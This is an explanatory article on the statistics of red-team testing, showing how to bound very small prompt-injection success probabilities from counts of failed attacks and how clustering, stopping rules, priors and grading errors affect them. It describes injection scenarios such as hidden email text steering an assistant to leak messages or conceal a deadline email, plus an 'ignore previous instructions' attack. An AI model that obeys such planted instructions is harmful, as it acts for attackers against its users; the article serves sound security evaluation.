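# Estimating very small attack success probabilities from finite red-team samples

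## Red-team tests and the quantity they estimate

Red-teaming means attacking a system, usually at its owner's request, to learn how it fails. AI companies do it before major releases and publish the number of attacks and the number or percentage that succeeded. Some well-defended systems now face many attacks with few or no successes, and readers of the security report have to work out how safe those systems are.

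Auto mode, a safeguard in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, is a recent case. It scans incoming material for suspicious instructions, and a classifier blocks actions that look dangerous. Before making it the default in August 2026, Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test the tool in 72 simulated attack situations, ten times each. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the model Claude Opus 5. The company does not conclude that the chance of a successful attack is zero, and it warns that auto mode "does not eliminate risk". An attack could have some probability of success and still fail in all 720 attempts. How large that probability could be depends first on what event it describes.

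### The parts of a test

The attacks in that test were prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the system act for the attacker. The system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report that accompanies the model) gives an example in which a user asks for a summary of an email, and hidden text in the email tells the system to send internal messages to an outsider. The attack can work because a language model receives the user's request and the email as one stream of text and has no structural way to keep them apart.

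*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models about 272,000 times. Each scenario fixed a harmless task for the user, a place where the attacker could insert text, the harmful action the attacker wanted, and the criteria for success. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls a marketing email in the inbox and wants the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

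An attempt is one run of one attack in one scenario. A judge, which may be a person, a program or another model, decides whether the attempt succeeded. Most of the competition's scenarios used two judges together. One checked whether the system had taken the harmful action, and the other scored whether its final reply concealed this from the user.

An attack success rate can be a share of attempts or of scenarios, and reports differ on which they use. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but at least one succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). A rate per attempt also depends on whether the count includes attempts that were never judged. Participants could try an attack, read the reply and then choose whether to send it for judging, and they sent only a quarter of what they tried. The 8,648 successes make up 3.2%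 of all attempts but 12.8% of the judged ones. Dziemian and colleagues divide by all attempts.

### From rate to probability

An attack success rate describes the results of a completed test. Someone deciding whether to rely on a system cares about future attempts, and so about the attack success probability, the unknown number that the rate estimates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain the difference with a medical trial in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. If 65% of the patients in a trial survive for three years, that is a fact about those patients. A claim that the treatment works concerns patients outside the trial, and it has no definite meaning until someone specifies which patients and which outcome.

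For attacks, they argue, there is no probability to estimate until the tester specifies a criterion for success, a distribution of attacker goals, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's knowledge and resources. They developed the scheme for jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to comply with a request it should refuse, but they intend it for red-teaming more widely. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, similarly argues that a measured rate depends on the model, the procedure for provoking failures, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling, and that a change in any of the last four changes the rate even when the model stays the same.

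The success criterion alone can greatly change the measured attack success rate. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) reports rates of 21.7% and 1.2% for the same recorded runs under two scoring rules. The looser rule, which gave the higher rate, counted a success whenever the system used the tool the attacker was targeting. The stricter rule also depended on the details of the action, so a system that used its email tool for the user's own purposes would not count as hijacked.

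The distribution of goals matters as much, and testers often choose the goals by writing a list. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that an earlier study had classed as forbidden political activities under OpenAI's usage policy. They judged that complying with one would clearly break the policy, that seven were borderline and that two were harmless. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in this category for two OpenAI models, but it is unclear what probability of harm those rates estimate when so few of the requests were clear violations.

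The 720 attempts on auto mode used attacks tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Later that August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on the same product. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that it worked in three or four runs out of five. The two results are compatible because they estimate success probabilities for different attackers. An adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to the defence, is a third kind of attacker.

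### One try or the best of many

Much of the argument in *Comparison requires valid measurement* concerns the number of tries, a test condition that reports often leave vague. Its main example is a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods on the model Llama 2 13B Chat. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which searches for a string of characters to append to a harmful request, scored 31%. Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's text-generation settings, scored 89%. Its inventors concluded that it was the more effective method.

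But the two figures came from different procedures. For Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the testers took one response per request. For Generation Exploitation, they took eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. If each response succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K responses is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. When p is 1% and K is 392, that chance is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

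They then reran part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models, with 100 requests and 49 responses per request at every setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under almost all settings. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose steeply with temperature, the setting that makes a model's output more random, because higher temperatures spread small chances of success over more requests. Suppose one request succeeds 40% of the time and another never does. The average for a single try is 20%, and with 49 tries the attacker gets one of the two. If each request instead succeeds 20% of the time, the average is the same, but the attacker almost certainly gets both within 49 tries.

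In a further test, they sent each unaltered request to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier survey, the best of 17 jailbreaking methods scored 88% on the same model, under a somewhat different judge. Simple repetition may account for much of the apparent success of more elaborate methods.

The best-of-many figure is still legitimate, and it is more relevant than the one-try figure when an attacker can retry easily and unnoticed. The only problem is comparing it with a one-try figure. Anthropic's system card reports both for Claude Opus 5 on a set of prompt injections. An attacker succeeds 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within fifteen. The card also sets that 2.0% beside the 3.1% success rate of a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Those are different quantities, but the comparison is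 informative because Opus 5 has the lower rate even though its attacker gets fifteen attempts.

### Three sources of chance

Even with the criterion, goals and conditions fixed, repeating the test would give a somewhat different count. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same attack on the same system can fail once and succeed the next time. Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already succeeded once, and many did not work again on the same model. The count also depends on the choice of scenarios, since a tester who had written 37 other scenarios would have found other weak spots. It also depends on the choice of attacks. In the competition, a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results, and a different set of entrants might have produced a different total. The notation in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language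 Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) has separate distributions for the harmful requests, for the attacker's prompts given a request, and for the model's responses given a prompt.

Scenarios and attacks need to be kept separate because averaging over scenarios measures something different from averaging over attacks. For example, an email assistant might have two uses, booking travel and paying invoices, and face two known attacks, X and Y. In the booking scenario, X succeeds 20% of the time and Y succeeds 4% of the time. In the invoice scenario, X never succeeds and Y succeeds 8% of the time.

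| Question | What varies | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will attack X work if someone repeats it in the booking scenario? | Model's output | 20% |
| Will attack X work in a scenario picked at random? | Output and scenario | 10% |
| Will an attack picked at random work in the booking scenario? | Output and attack | 12% |
| Will a random attack work in a random scenario? | All three | 8% |
| Will the better attack for each scenario work in one try? | Output and scenario | 14% |
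| Will it work at least once in ten tries? | Output and scenario | 73% |

The assistant is the same in every row. A company that uses it only to pay invoices would want a different figure, either 4% for a random attack or 8% for the better attack.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives a real example. It reports two tests with 200 attempts per scenario, both with the model's extended reasoning switched on and extra safeguards off. Attacks succeeded in 0.56% of attempts in coding tasks and 0.54% in tasks where the model operates a graphical interface. But the coding successes, about 45 of them, came from 13 of 40 scenarios, while the 15 or so in the graphical test all came from one scenario out of 14, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time. Whether 0.54% is a useful forecast therefore depends heavily on how often users encounter situations like that one.

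The same problem arises in ordinary AI benchmarks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the margin of error is larger for the wider population because it has to allow for chance in which questions went into the benchmark. Running each question more times reduces the noise from the model's inconsistency, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The same is true of repeating the scenarios in a security test.

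### The binomial model and the 95% bound

The binomial model is the simplest way to draw conclusions about the success probability from a count of successes. It treats the test as n independent attempts, each of which succeeds with the same probability p. The chance of exactly k successes is pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ multiplied by the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. When k is zero, this chance is (1 − p)ⁿ. The model fits the email example exactly, with p at 8%, if the tester draws a fresh scenario and a fresh attack at random for every attempt.

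If the true probability of success were 0.1% per attempt, a test of 720 independent attempts would still record no successful attacks 49% of the time, so that result is weak evidence against a probability of that size. If the true probability were 0.5%, only 2.7% of such tests would record no successful attacks, so the result starts to count as evidence against probabilities of around that size.

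An upper confidence bound turns this kind of reasoning into a rule for calculating a limit on p from the number of attempts and successes. Over many repetitions of the whole experiment, a 95% limit lies at or above the true p at least 95% of the time, whatever p is. For no successes in 720 attempts, the limit is about 0.4%, by a shortcut called the rule of three. If the true probability is 0.5%, about 97 tests in 100 will contain at least one success and correctly give a limit above 0.5%. The other three will be clean, with no successes, and their limit of 0.4% will be too low. A reader with a single clean report cannot tell whether its limit is too low.

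The probability that p is below 0.4% depends on what systems were like before testing, so it can differ from the bound's 95% confidence level. Suppose 90 of 100 systems have a true attack success probability of 0.5% and the other ten have 0.01%. If each system faces 720 independent attempts, about two of the 90 and nine of the ten will show no successes. Roughly a fifth of the systems with no successes then have a true probability above the bound, even though the bound is too low for only about two of all 100 systems, which is within its 5% error rate.

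The bound also accounts only for random sampling error under the assumed model. If the judge misses successful attacks, they are recorded as failures, and the formula does not correct for this. The bound does not cover attacks outside the pool the testers sampled from. In the auto mode test, the assumption of independence is doubtful because the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each, and ten runs of the same scenario are likely to succeed or fail together.

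## What zero successes in n attempts shows

When every attempt in a test fails, the upper confidence bound is easy to calculate by hand. This calculation gave the limit of about 0.4% for the 720 failed attempts on auto mode. Doctors have used the same calculation for decades to judge operations and drugs that have not yet harmed anyone.

### The bound and the rule of three

Under the binomial model, the chance of a clean test, (1 − p)ⁿ, shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which it reaches 5%:

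(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For any p above this value, fewer than 5% of tests would come out clean.

The shortcut comes from taking natural logarithms of both sides, which gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n. For 720 attempts, the exact bound is 0.415% and the shortcut gives 0.417%. The difference matters only in very small tests. With ten attempts, the exact bound is 26% and the shortcut gives 30%. The shortcut is always slightly too high, and therefore cautious.

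For a different confidence level, only the numerator of the bound changes, so the bound is 4.6/n at 99% and 6.9/n at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.1% takes only 2.3 times as many attempts for the same bound, while cutting the bound to a tenth at the same confidence level takes ten times as many.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand made the rule of three well known in 1983 with the medical article "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", though Louis had published on the same problem two years earlier. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). Kaur applies it to AI red-teaming, where 520 harmful prompts with no harmful output give an upper limit of 0.57%.

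If a few attempts do succeed, the bound is the value of p at which so few successes would have a 5% chance. For one success, the equation is

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

and the answer is about 4.7/n. After two successes the bound is about 6.3/n, and after three it is about 7.8/n. One success among the 720 attempts on auto mode would have raised the limit from 0.42% to 0.66%. That is a modest change in the estimate, but a success that testers can reproduce also proves that the attack is possible, and no number of failures can prove that it is impossible.

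### The hackmyclaw challenge

In February 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI assistant an email address and invited strangers to trick it into revealing a file of secrets. The assistant, called Fiu, ran on the agent software OpenClaw with the model Claude Opus 4.6. About fifteen lines of security instructions told it never to reveal credentials or act on commands in emails. The rules on the challenge's website, hackmyclaw (2026), allowed any injection in the subject or body of an email and banned automated mass-sending. The first person to extract the file would win a bounty, which eventually reached $1,000. Fiu could send email but was told not to reply without its owner's approval, so an attacker would normally hear back only if the attack had worked.

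Irarrázaval posted the AI agent's email address on the forum Hacker News and three days later counted 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders (*What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison reported in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (2026) that by June about 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts, which cost $500 in model usage, and nobody had obtained the secret.

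If the 6,000 attempts were independent draws from one population of emails, the 95% upper bound on the success probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/6000), or about 1 in 2,000. That bound applies to the emails this crowd would send to this assistant, Fiu. Most were one-shot attempts, and Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanged twenty messages with the assistant would be more dangerous than someone sending twenty variations at once. Independence is also doubtful. One person sent twenty variations in four minutes, and after a few hundred attacks Fiu began to skip emails that looked like more of the same, so Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, Fiu wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise, a warning that an assistant receiving one malicious email among a hundred ordinary ones would not have.

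If the emails have different probabilities of success, the bound still applies to their average, provided the attempts are independent. The chance that all n fail is the product of their separate chances of failing, which is never larger than (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the average probability of success. The bound is much less informative about the best emails. If twelve of the 6,000 each had a 22% chance of working and the rest had no chance, all twelve would still fail about 5% of the time, and an attacker who knew which twelve they were could send them again.

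Even for the average email, a success probability of 1 in 2,000 is reassuring only if attacks are rare. At that probability, if an assistant receives 100 malicious emails, there is a 5% chance that at least one attack will succeed. With 2,000 emails, the chance is 63%. Willison takes the result as a sign that training against injection has made these attacks much harder. But he still advises against deploying a system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because the failed attempts give "no guarantees" against a more sophisticated attacker.

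The challenge cost about 8 cents an attempt, and each participant made about three attempts. At those rates, smaller bounds soon become expensive:

| Target for the 95% bound | Attempts, all failing | Model usage | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000) | 3,000 | $250 | 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000) | 30,000 | $2,500 | 10,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ (1 in a million) | 3 million | $250,000 | 1 million |
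| 10⁻⁹ (1 in a billion) | 3 billion | $250 million | 1 billion |

If money were the only constraint, a large company could afford the attempts in the third row and perhaps the fourth. Finding a billion people to write injections would be much harder, and the success probabilities that cryptography aims for are far smaller still. Automated attacks would remove the need for people, but the bound would then apply only to the kinds of attacks the automated attacker generates.

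The table also applies only if every attempt fails, which is unlikely unless the system is much safer than the target. A system whose true attack success probability equals the target has only a 5% chance of completing the test without a successful attack. That chance rises to 74% for a system ten times safer and 97% for one a hundred times safer. A developer who wants to demonstrate 1 in 1,000 with 3,000 attempts therefore has a good chance of doing so only if the true probability is nearer 1 in 10,000.

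The same arithmetic applies to ordinary software. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) also arrives at about three billion failure-free runs for a bound of 10⁻⁹, and it describes a way to reduce that number. Suppose a mathematical proof rules out failure on all but a fraction w of the inputs. Testers can then sample only from that fraction, which cuts the number of runs by a factor of 1/w. If the proof covers 99% of inputs, 30 million runs are enough. However, nobody has such a proof for how a large language model will respond to 99% of possible emails.

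### Normal, Clopper–Pearson and Wilson intervals

Many AI evaluations report error bars from a textbook formula based on the normal distribution. If r is the observed success rate, the 95% interval is r ± 1.96 √(r(1 − r)/n). When r is zero, the square root is zero, and the interval runs from 0 to 0. This happens because the formula uses the variation within the sample to estimate how much results vary, and there is no variation in the sample when every attempt fails.

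This absurd result is common when successes are rare. If the true probability is 0.1%, about half of all tests with 720 attempts will have no successes, and the normal interval will exclude the true value in every one of them. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small evaluations to see how often such intervals contain the true value. With 100 questions and true success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, nominal 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time on average. They performed much worse when the true probability was near zero, as it usually will be in a security test of a good system.

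Two older methods avoid the collapse. The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, comes from exact binomial calculations like the one above. The Wilson interval, from 1927, keeps the normal approximation but includes every value of p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from p itself. When the observed rate is zero, these are the values with p² ≤ 1.96² p(1 − p)/n, which gives an upper limit of 3.84/(n + 3.84).

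Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, report a case of this kind. They tested prompt injections against Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 144 pairings of a user's banking task with an attacker's goal. One standard attack, which tells the model to ignore its previous instructions, succeeded in none of them, and the Wilson interval they give runs from 0 to 2.60%. The other methods give different upper limits for the same data:

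| Method | Two-sided 95% interval | One-sided 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 0 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 2.53% | 2.06% |
| Wilson | 2.60% | 1.84% |

The columns differ because a two-sided interval splits its 5% error rate equally, allowing a 2.5% chance that the upper limit is too low and a 2.5% chance that the lower limit is too high. After zero successes the lower limit is zero, which cannot be too high, so the second 2.5% goes unused. As GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains, the interval then has 97.5% confidence. Its upper limit is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n, which for hackmyclaw is 1 in 1,600 instead of 1 in 2,000. Both limits are valid, but a reader comparing two reports needs to know which kind each one uses.

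Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals over Clopper–Pearson, which they consider too wide in practice. This makes sense for comparing models on a benchmark, where intervals only need to perform well on average. Clopper–Pearson is the better choice for a safety limit because its guarantee holds for every value of p. The one-sided Wilson limit of 1.84% lacks that guarantee. If the true probability were 1.85%, a test would produce zero successes nearly 7% of the time, and the limit would then be too low.

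Still, the choice of attack mattered far more than the choice of interval. All the limits in the table were for a weaker attack than the one Chen and colleagues developed by reinforcement learning, which succeeded in about 12.6% of cases on the same tasks and model.

### What a Bayesian would conclude

Bayesian methods can give the probability that p lies below a limit, but they need a prior, a distribution of how plausible each value of p was before the test. After zero successes in n attempts, the updated plausibility of each value is its prior plausibility multiplied by (1 − p)ⁿ and rescaled so that the total is 1.

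The simplest prior is uniform, treating all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Updating it on k successes in n attempts gives Laplace's rule of succession, under which the next attempt succeeds with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). If all n attempts fail, this is 1/(n + 2), or 1 in 6,002 for hackmyclaw. There is then a 95% probability that p is below 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), which is almost exactly the confidence bound. So someone who accepts the uniform prior can read the rule of three as meaning that p is below 3/n with about 95% probability.

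But the uniform prior is a strange belief about a well-defended system, because it implies an even chance, before the test, that more than half of all attacks would succeed. A common alternative is the Jeffreys prior, whose density is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)) and so puts more weight near 0 and 1. Its advantage is that the same rule gives equivalent priors whether one works with probabilities, odds or some other scale. After n failures, it gives the next attempt a success probability of 1/(2n + 2), about half of Laplace's figure, and a 95% upper limit of about 1.9/n.

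Someone with no idea of even the order of magnitude might instead treat each factor of ten as equally likely, down to some smallest plausible value. Someone else might bring in evidence from a similar system. After 6,000 failures, they would reach these conclusions:

| Prior | Next attempt succeeds | 95% limit on p | Next 6,000 all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 50% |
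| Jeffreys | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 3,100 | 71% |
| Each factor of ten equally likely, down to 1 in a million | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 6,100 | 85% |
| Each factor of ten equally likely, down to 1 in a billion | 1 in 69,000 | 1 in 12,000 | 94% |
| Uniform, updated with 1 success in 99 attempts on a similar system | 1 in 3,100 | 1 in 1,300 | 25% |

The data are the same in every row, but the probability for the next attempt varies by a factor of more than twenty. The third and fourth rows differ only in how small a probability each person was willing to consider, and the test provides almost no evidence about that. The chance of seeing no successes in 6,000 attempts is 94% if p is 1 in 100,000 and almost 100% if p is 1 in a billion. Since the result is nearly as likely under either value, it should barely change anyone's view of their relative plausibility.

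Kaur makes a similar point by comparing a harm rate with one half as large. A clean run of 520 prompts shifts the odds between rates of 0.1% and 0.05% towards the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3. The 6,000 emails shift those odds by a factor of 20, but they shift the odds between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000 by only 3%.

Statisticians disagree about how to choose the prior. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002), Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue for using real prior knowledge. They revisit an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand about two contrast agents for X-rays. The established agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the known risk of the old one. A doctor might instead begin by expecting the new agent to carry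 about the same risk as the old one, and be 95% sure that its risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the doctor's 95% upper limit would be 0.11%, and the probability of a serious reaction in the next patient would be 0.022%.

They also warn against treating an upper limit as a cautious estimate for every purpose. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive in a screening programme that had given about 13,000 correct negatives and no false positives. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% using the upper limit of 3/13,000 as the false-positive rate, but 5.3% using the average from a considered prior. The upper limit overstated the false-positive rate, which made an illness she really had look less likely. Similarly, if a prompt-injection detector has never raised a false alarm, a generous limit on its false-alarm rate could make its first alarm too easy to dismiss.

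For attacks on AI systems, knowledge comparable to the old agent's record is scarce. A prior from an earlier model may be out of date, and a developer's prior may be optimistic. The confidence bound has the advantage of not requiring an agreed prior. Anyone who quotes a probability well below 1/n should explain where the extra information came from.

### Stopping early and starting again

The discussion so far has assumed that n is fixed in advance. Public challenges rarely work that way, and people could check the hackmyclaw count at 4,000 attempts and again at 6,000. This doesn't make the upper limit less reliable as long as every attempt has failed. Suppose the true probability is 1 in 1,000. A test with no successes can give an upper limit below that only after about 3,000 failures in a row, and the first 3,000 attempts all fail only 5% of the time, no matter when the testers planned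 to stop.

The error rate rises if testers continue after a success until they get the limit they want. To claim a limit of 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 attempts with no successes, 4,700 with one, 6,300 with two or 7,800 with three. If the true probability is slightly above 1 in 1,000, they have a 5% chance of wrongly making the claim at the first of these points. The total chance rises to 7.6% if they may continue to the second point, 9.4% if they may continue to the third and 10.8% if they may continue to the fourth.

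One remedy is to divide the 5% error probability in advance, for example by allowing 2.5% for a claim with no successes, 1.25% for a claim with one, and so on. The upper limit after a clean test then rises from 3/n to 3.7/n. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses a more refined version, a confidence sequence, which stays valid however often testers check the results. The constant is somewhat larger, but the number of attempts needed still grows in proportion to 1/p.

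The upper limit on the success probability can depend on when the testers planned to stop, even if the record is the same. Suppose the 5,000th email to Fiu had worked and the challenge had ended there. If the organiser had always intended to stop at 5,000 emails, the 95% limit would be 4.7/5,000, or about 1 in 1,050. If he had intended to stop at the first success, the limit would be based on the probability that the first 4,999 attempts all fail, and would be about 1 in 1,670. A Bayesian with a given prior gets the same answer under both plans, because the likelihood of the record is p(1 − p)⁴⁹⁹⁹ either way, where p is the success probability. Some statisticians consider this a strong argument for the Bayesian approach. Testers who report confidence bounds should state the stopping plan along with the count.

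Restarting the count after a failure is more dangerous. Littlewood and Wright (1997) studied this problem in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, using the example of software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The requirement was 99% confidence that the software would fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, which takes 4,603 simulated demands without a failure. After a failure, engineers would fix the fault and, under one proposal, restart the same test from zero. This is less strict than it sounds, because it ignores the failure as well as the earlier successes. A system that took the test often enough would eventually pass even if nobody fixed anything.

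Suppose 1 in 1,000 attacks succeed against a system, and red-teamers restart their count after every success until they have 3,000 failures in a row. Each start has a 5% chance of reaching 3,000, so after 14 starts they are more likely than not to have a clean run to publish. Readers who see only that run will calculate an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the success rate, but the limit deserves far less than 95% confidence.

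Littlewood and Wright propose keeping all the evidence instead. With a uniform prior, the conclusion depends only on the total numbers of demands and failures. The initial target is 4,602 demands, one fewer than in the classical calculation, and a single failure raises the required total to 6,635. If that failure comes on the 1,000th demand, the repaired software must run for another 5,635 demands without failing. If it comes on the 4,602nd, only 2,033 more are needed, so the second test is shorter than the first.

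They consider that too lenient and prefer a requirement about future performance, such as a 99% chance of no failures in the next 46 demands. This also takes 4,602 demands without a failure at first, but one failure raises the total to 9,229. Even if that failure comes on the last demand of the first test, at least 4,627 more are needed.

Both rules treat the repaired system as neither better nor worse than the old one. This is pessimistic if the repair works, but Littlewood and Wright admit that it could be far too optimistic if the repair is bad, since a bad repair can introduce a new fault of any size. Developers who retrain a model to resist a successful injection face the same uncertainty, because retraining may change how the model responds to attacks that used to fail. If they count the earlier failed attacks towards the new model's limit, they assume that those attacks would still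 fail, which they can check by rerunning them.

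## Dependent attempts and imperfect grading

The limit of 3/n assumes that the attempts are independent and that the judge grades each one correctly. Tests of prompt injection seldom meet either condition. Testers usually write a few dozen scenarios and attack each of them many times, so attempts on the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Judges also make mistakes, which can easily outnumber the real successes when those are rare.

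### What 200 attempts on one scenario are worth

Suppose that in one scenario an email assistant never opens the attachment that carries the injection. All 200 attempts in that scenario will fail for the same reason. After the first few failures, the rest provide almost no information about other scenarios, where the assistant might read the injection.

Statisticians measure this kind of dependence with the intraclass correlation, ρ. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the proportion of the total variance in outcomes that comes from differences between groups, which here are scenarios. ρ is 0 if every scenario has the same success probability, and 1 if attacks on each scenario either always succeed or always fail. If the average success probability is p, knowing that one attempt on a scenario succeeded raises the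 probability that another attempt on it will succeed from p to p + ρ(1 − p).

With m attempts on each scenario, the variance of the overall success rate is larger than it would be for independent attempts by a factor that the survey statistician Leslie Kish called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The formula adds ρ for each of the m − 1 other attempts on the same scenario because each attempt is correlated with them. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective number of attempts. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, is a typical case. It collected 2,400 answers by running 120 prompts 20 times each. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the design effect was 5.9 and the 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones.

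The effective number of attempts cannot exceed the number of scenarios divided by ρ, however large m is. When ρ is 1, each scenario counts once. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for AI evaluations for this reason, and describes them as a sliding scale between treating each group as one observation and treating every answer as a separate observation.

### The Opus 5 results for coding and computer use

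In the coding and computer-use tests from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the attacker was Shade, an automated tool from the security firm Gray Swan that improves its injections by search and reinforcement learning. The table adds two-sided Clopper–Pearson intervals to the results:

| | Coding | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 40 | 14 |
| Attempts | 8,000 | 2,800 |
| Success rate per attempt | 0.56% | 0.54% |
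| 95% interval, treating attempts as independent | 0.41% to 0.75% | 0.30% to 0.88% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 (33%) | 1 (7%) |
| 95% interval for the share of scenarios | 19% to 49% | 0.2% to 34% |

For computer use, if Shade attacked the same 14 scenarios again in the same way, the long-run share of successful attempts would probably lie in the interval from 0.30% to 0.88%. The interval from 0.2% to 34% is for the share of new scenarios of the same kind that Shade would break at least once in 200 attempts. A company that wants to use the model for its own tasks needs the second interval, which is so wide because 14 scenarios are a small sample.

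Neither interval applies to the success rate per attempt across new scenarios. In the one scenario that Shade broke, it succeeded 7.5% of the time, against 0.54% overall, which puts ρ at about 0.07. With 200 attempts per scenario, even this small ρ gives a design effect of about 15, so the 2,800 attempts are equivalent to about 190 independent ones. The standard error of the success rate rises from 0.14 to 0.54 percentage points, as large as the rate itself. Ten times as many attempts on the same scenarios would raise the effective number only to about 200.

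Even these figures depend on a single scenario. If the testers had left it out, they would have recorded no successes in 2,600 attempts, and the rule of three would have given an upper limit of 0.12%. The scenarios are also not a random sample of what users do, and Shade trained directly on the ones it then attacked. Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive threat model, since real attackers rarely know the target so well or get so many attempts.

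In the coding test, the effective number of attempts depends on how the 45 or so successes were spread over the 13 scenarios, which the card does not report. If they were spread evenly, the 8,000 attempts are equivalent to about 3,300 independent ones. If one scenario had 33 successes and the other twelve had one each, they are equivalent to about 330. Publishing the count for each scenario would resolve this uncertainty without further testing. The 27 scenarios without a success may still be vulnerable, since 200 failures on one scenario only limit its success probability to 1.5%.

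Clustering affects comparisons between models less when the models face the same scenarios, because a hard scenario is then hard for both. Shade succeeded in 7 of the 14 computer-use scenarios against the older Claude Opus 4.8 and in one against Opus 5. Two equally vulnerable models would show a gap that large only about 3% of the time, even in a calculation that ignores the shared scenarios. By contrast, when Anthropic switched extended reasoning off, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.39% of the time without extra safeguards and 0.43% with them. Anthropic treats this difference of one successful attempt in 2,800 as noise.

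### Choosing the unit

Adaptive probing, like repeated attempts on a scenario, creates dependence. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, adjusting each one after seeing the last result, has run one trial. An independent repetition would need a different person or random seed, with nothing carried over. Counting every probe as a trial multiplies n by the number of probes in the campaign, and Kaur considers this the most likely way for an evaluator to overstate the evidence.

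On that view, the hackmyclaw challenge had about 2,000 trials, one for each participant, and the 6,000 emails were steps within them. The limit of 1 in 2,000 per email then becomes a limit of 1 in 670 on the chance that someone from the same crowd, making a similar effort, would get the secret.

Kaur also gives an example of a published result with mismatched units. In the model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, but readers can't calculate the rate per response because the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. For one of the four prompts, about half of the responses were harmful.

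### How success grows with more tries

Clustering also changes how an attacker's chance of success grows with repeated tries. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for at least one success in k independent tries applies only if every scenario has the same success probability p. If scenarios have different probabilities pᵢ, the share that the attacker breaks within k tries is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. For k above 1, this share is always lower than the formula gives when p is the average of the pᵢ, because the attacker breaks the weak scenarios early and the later tries are on strong ones.

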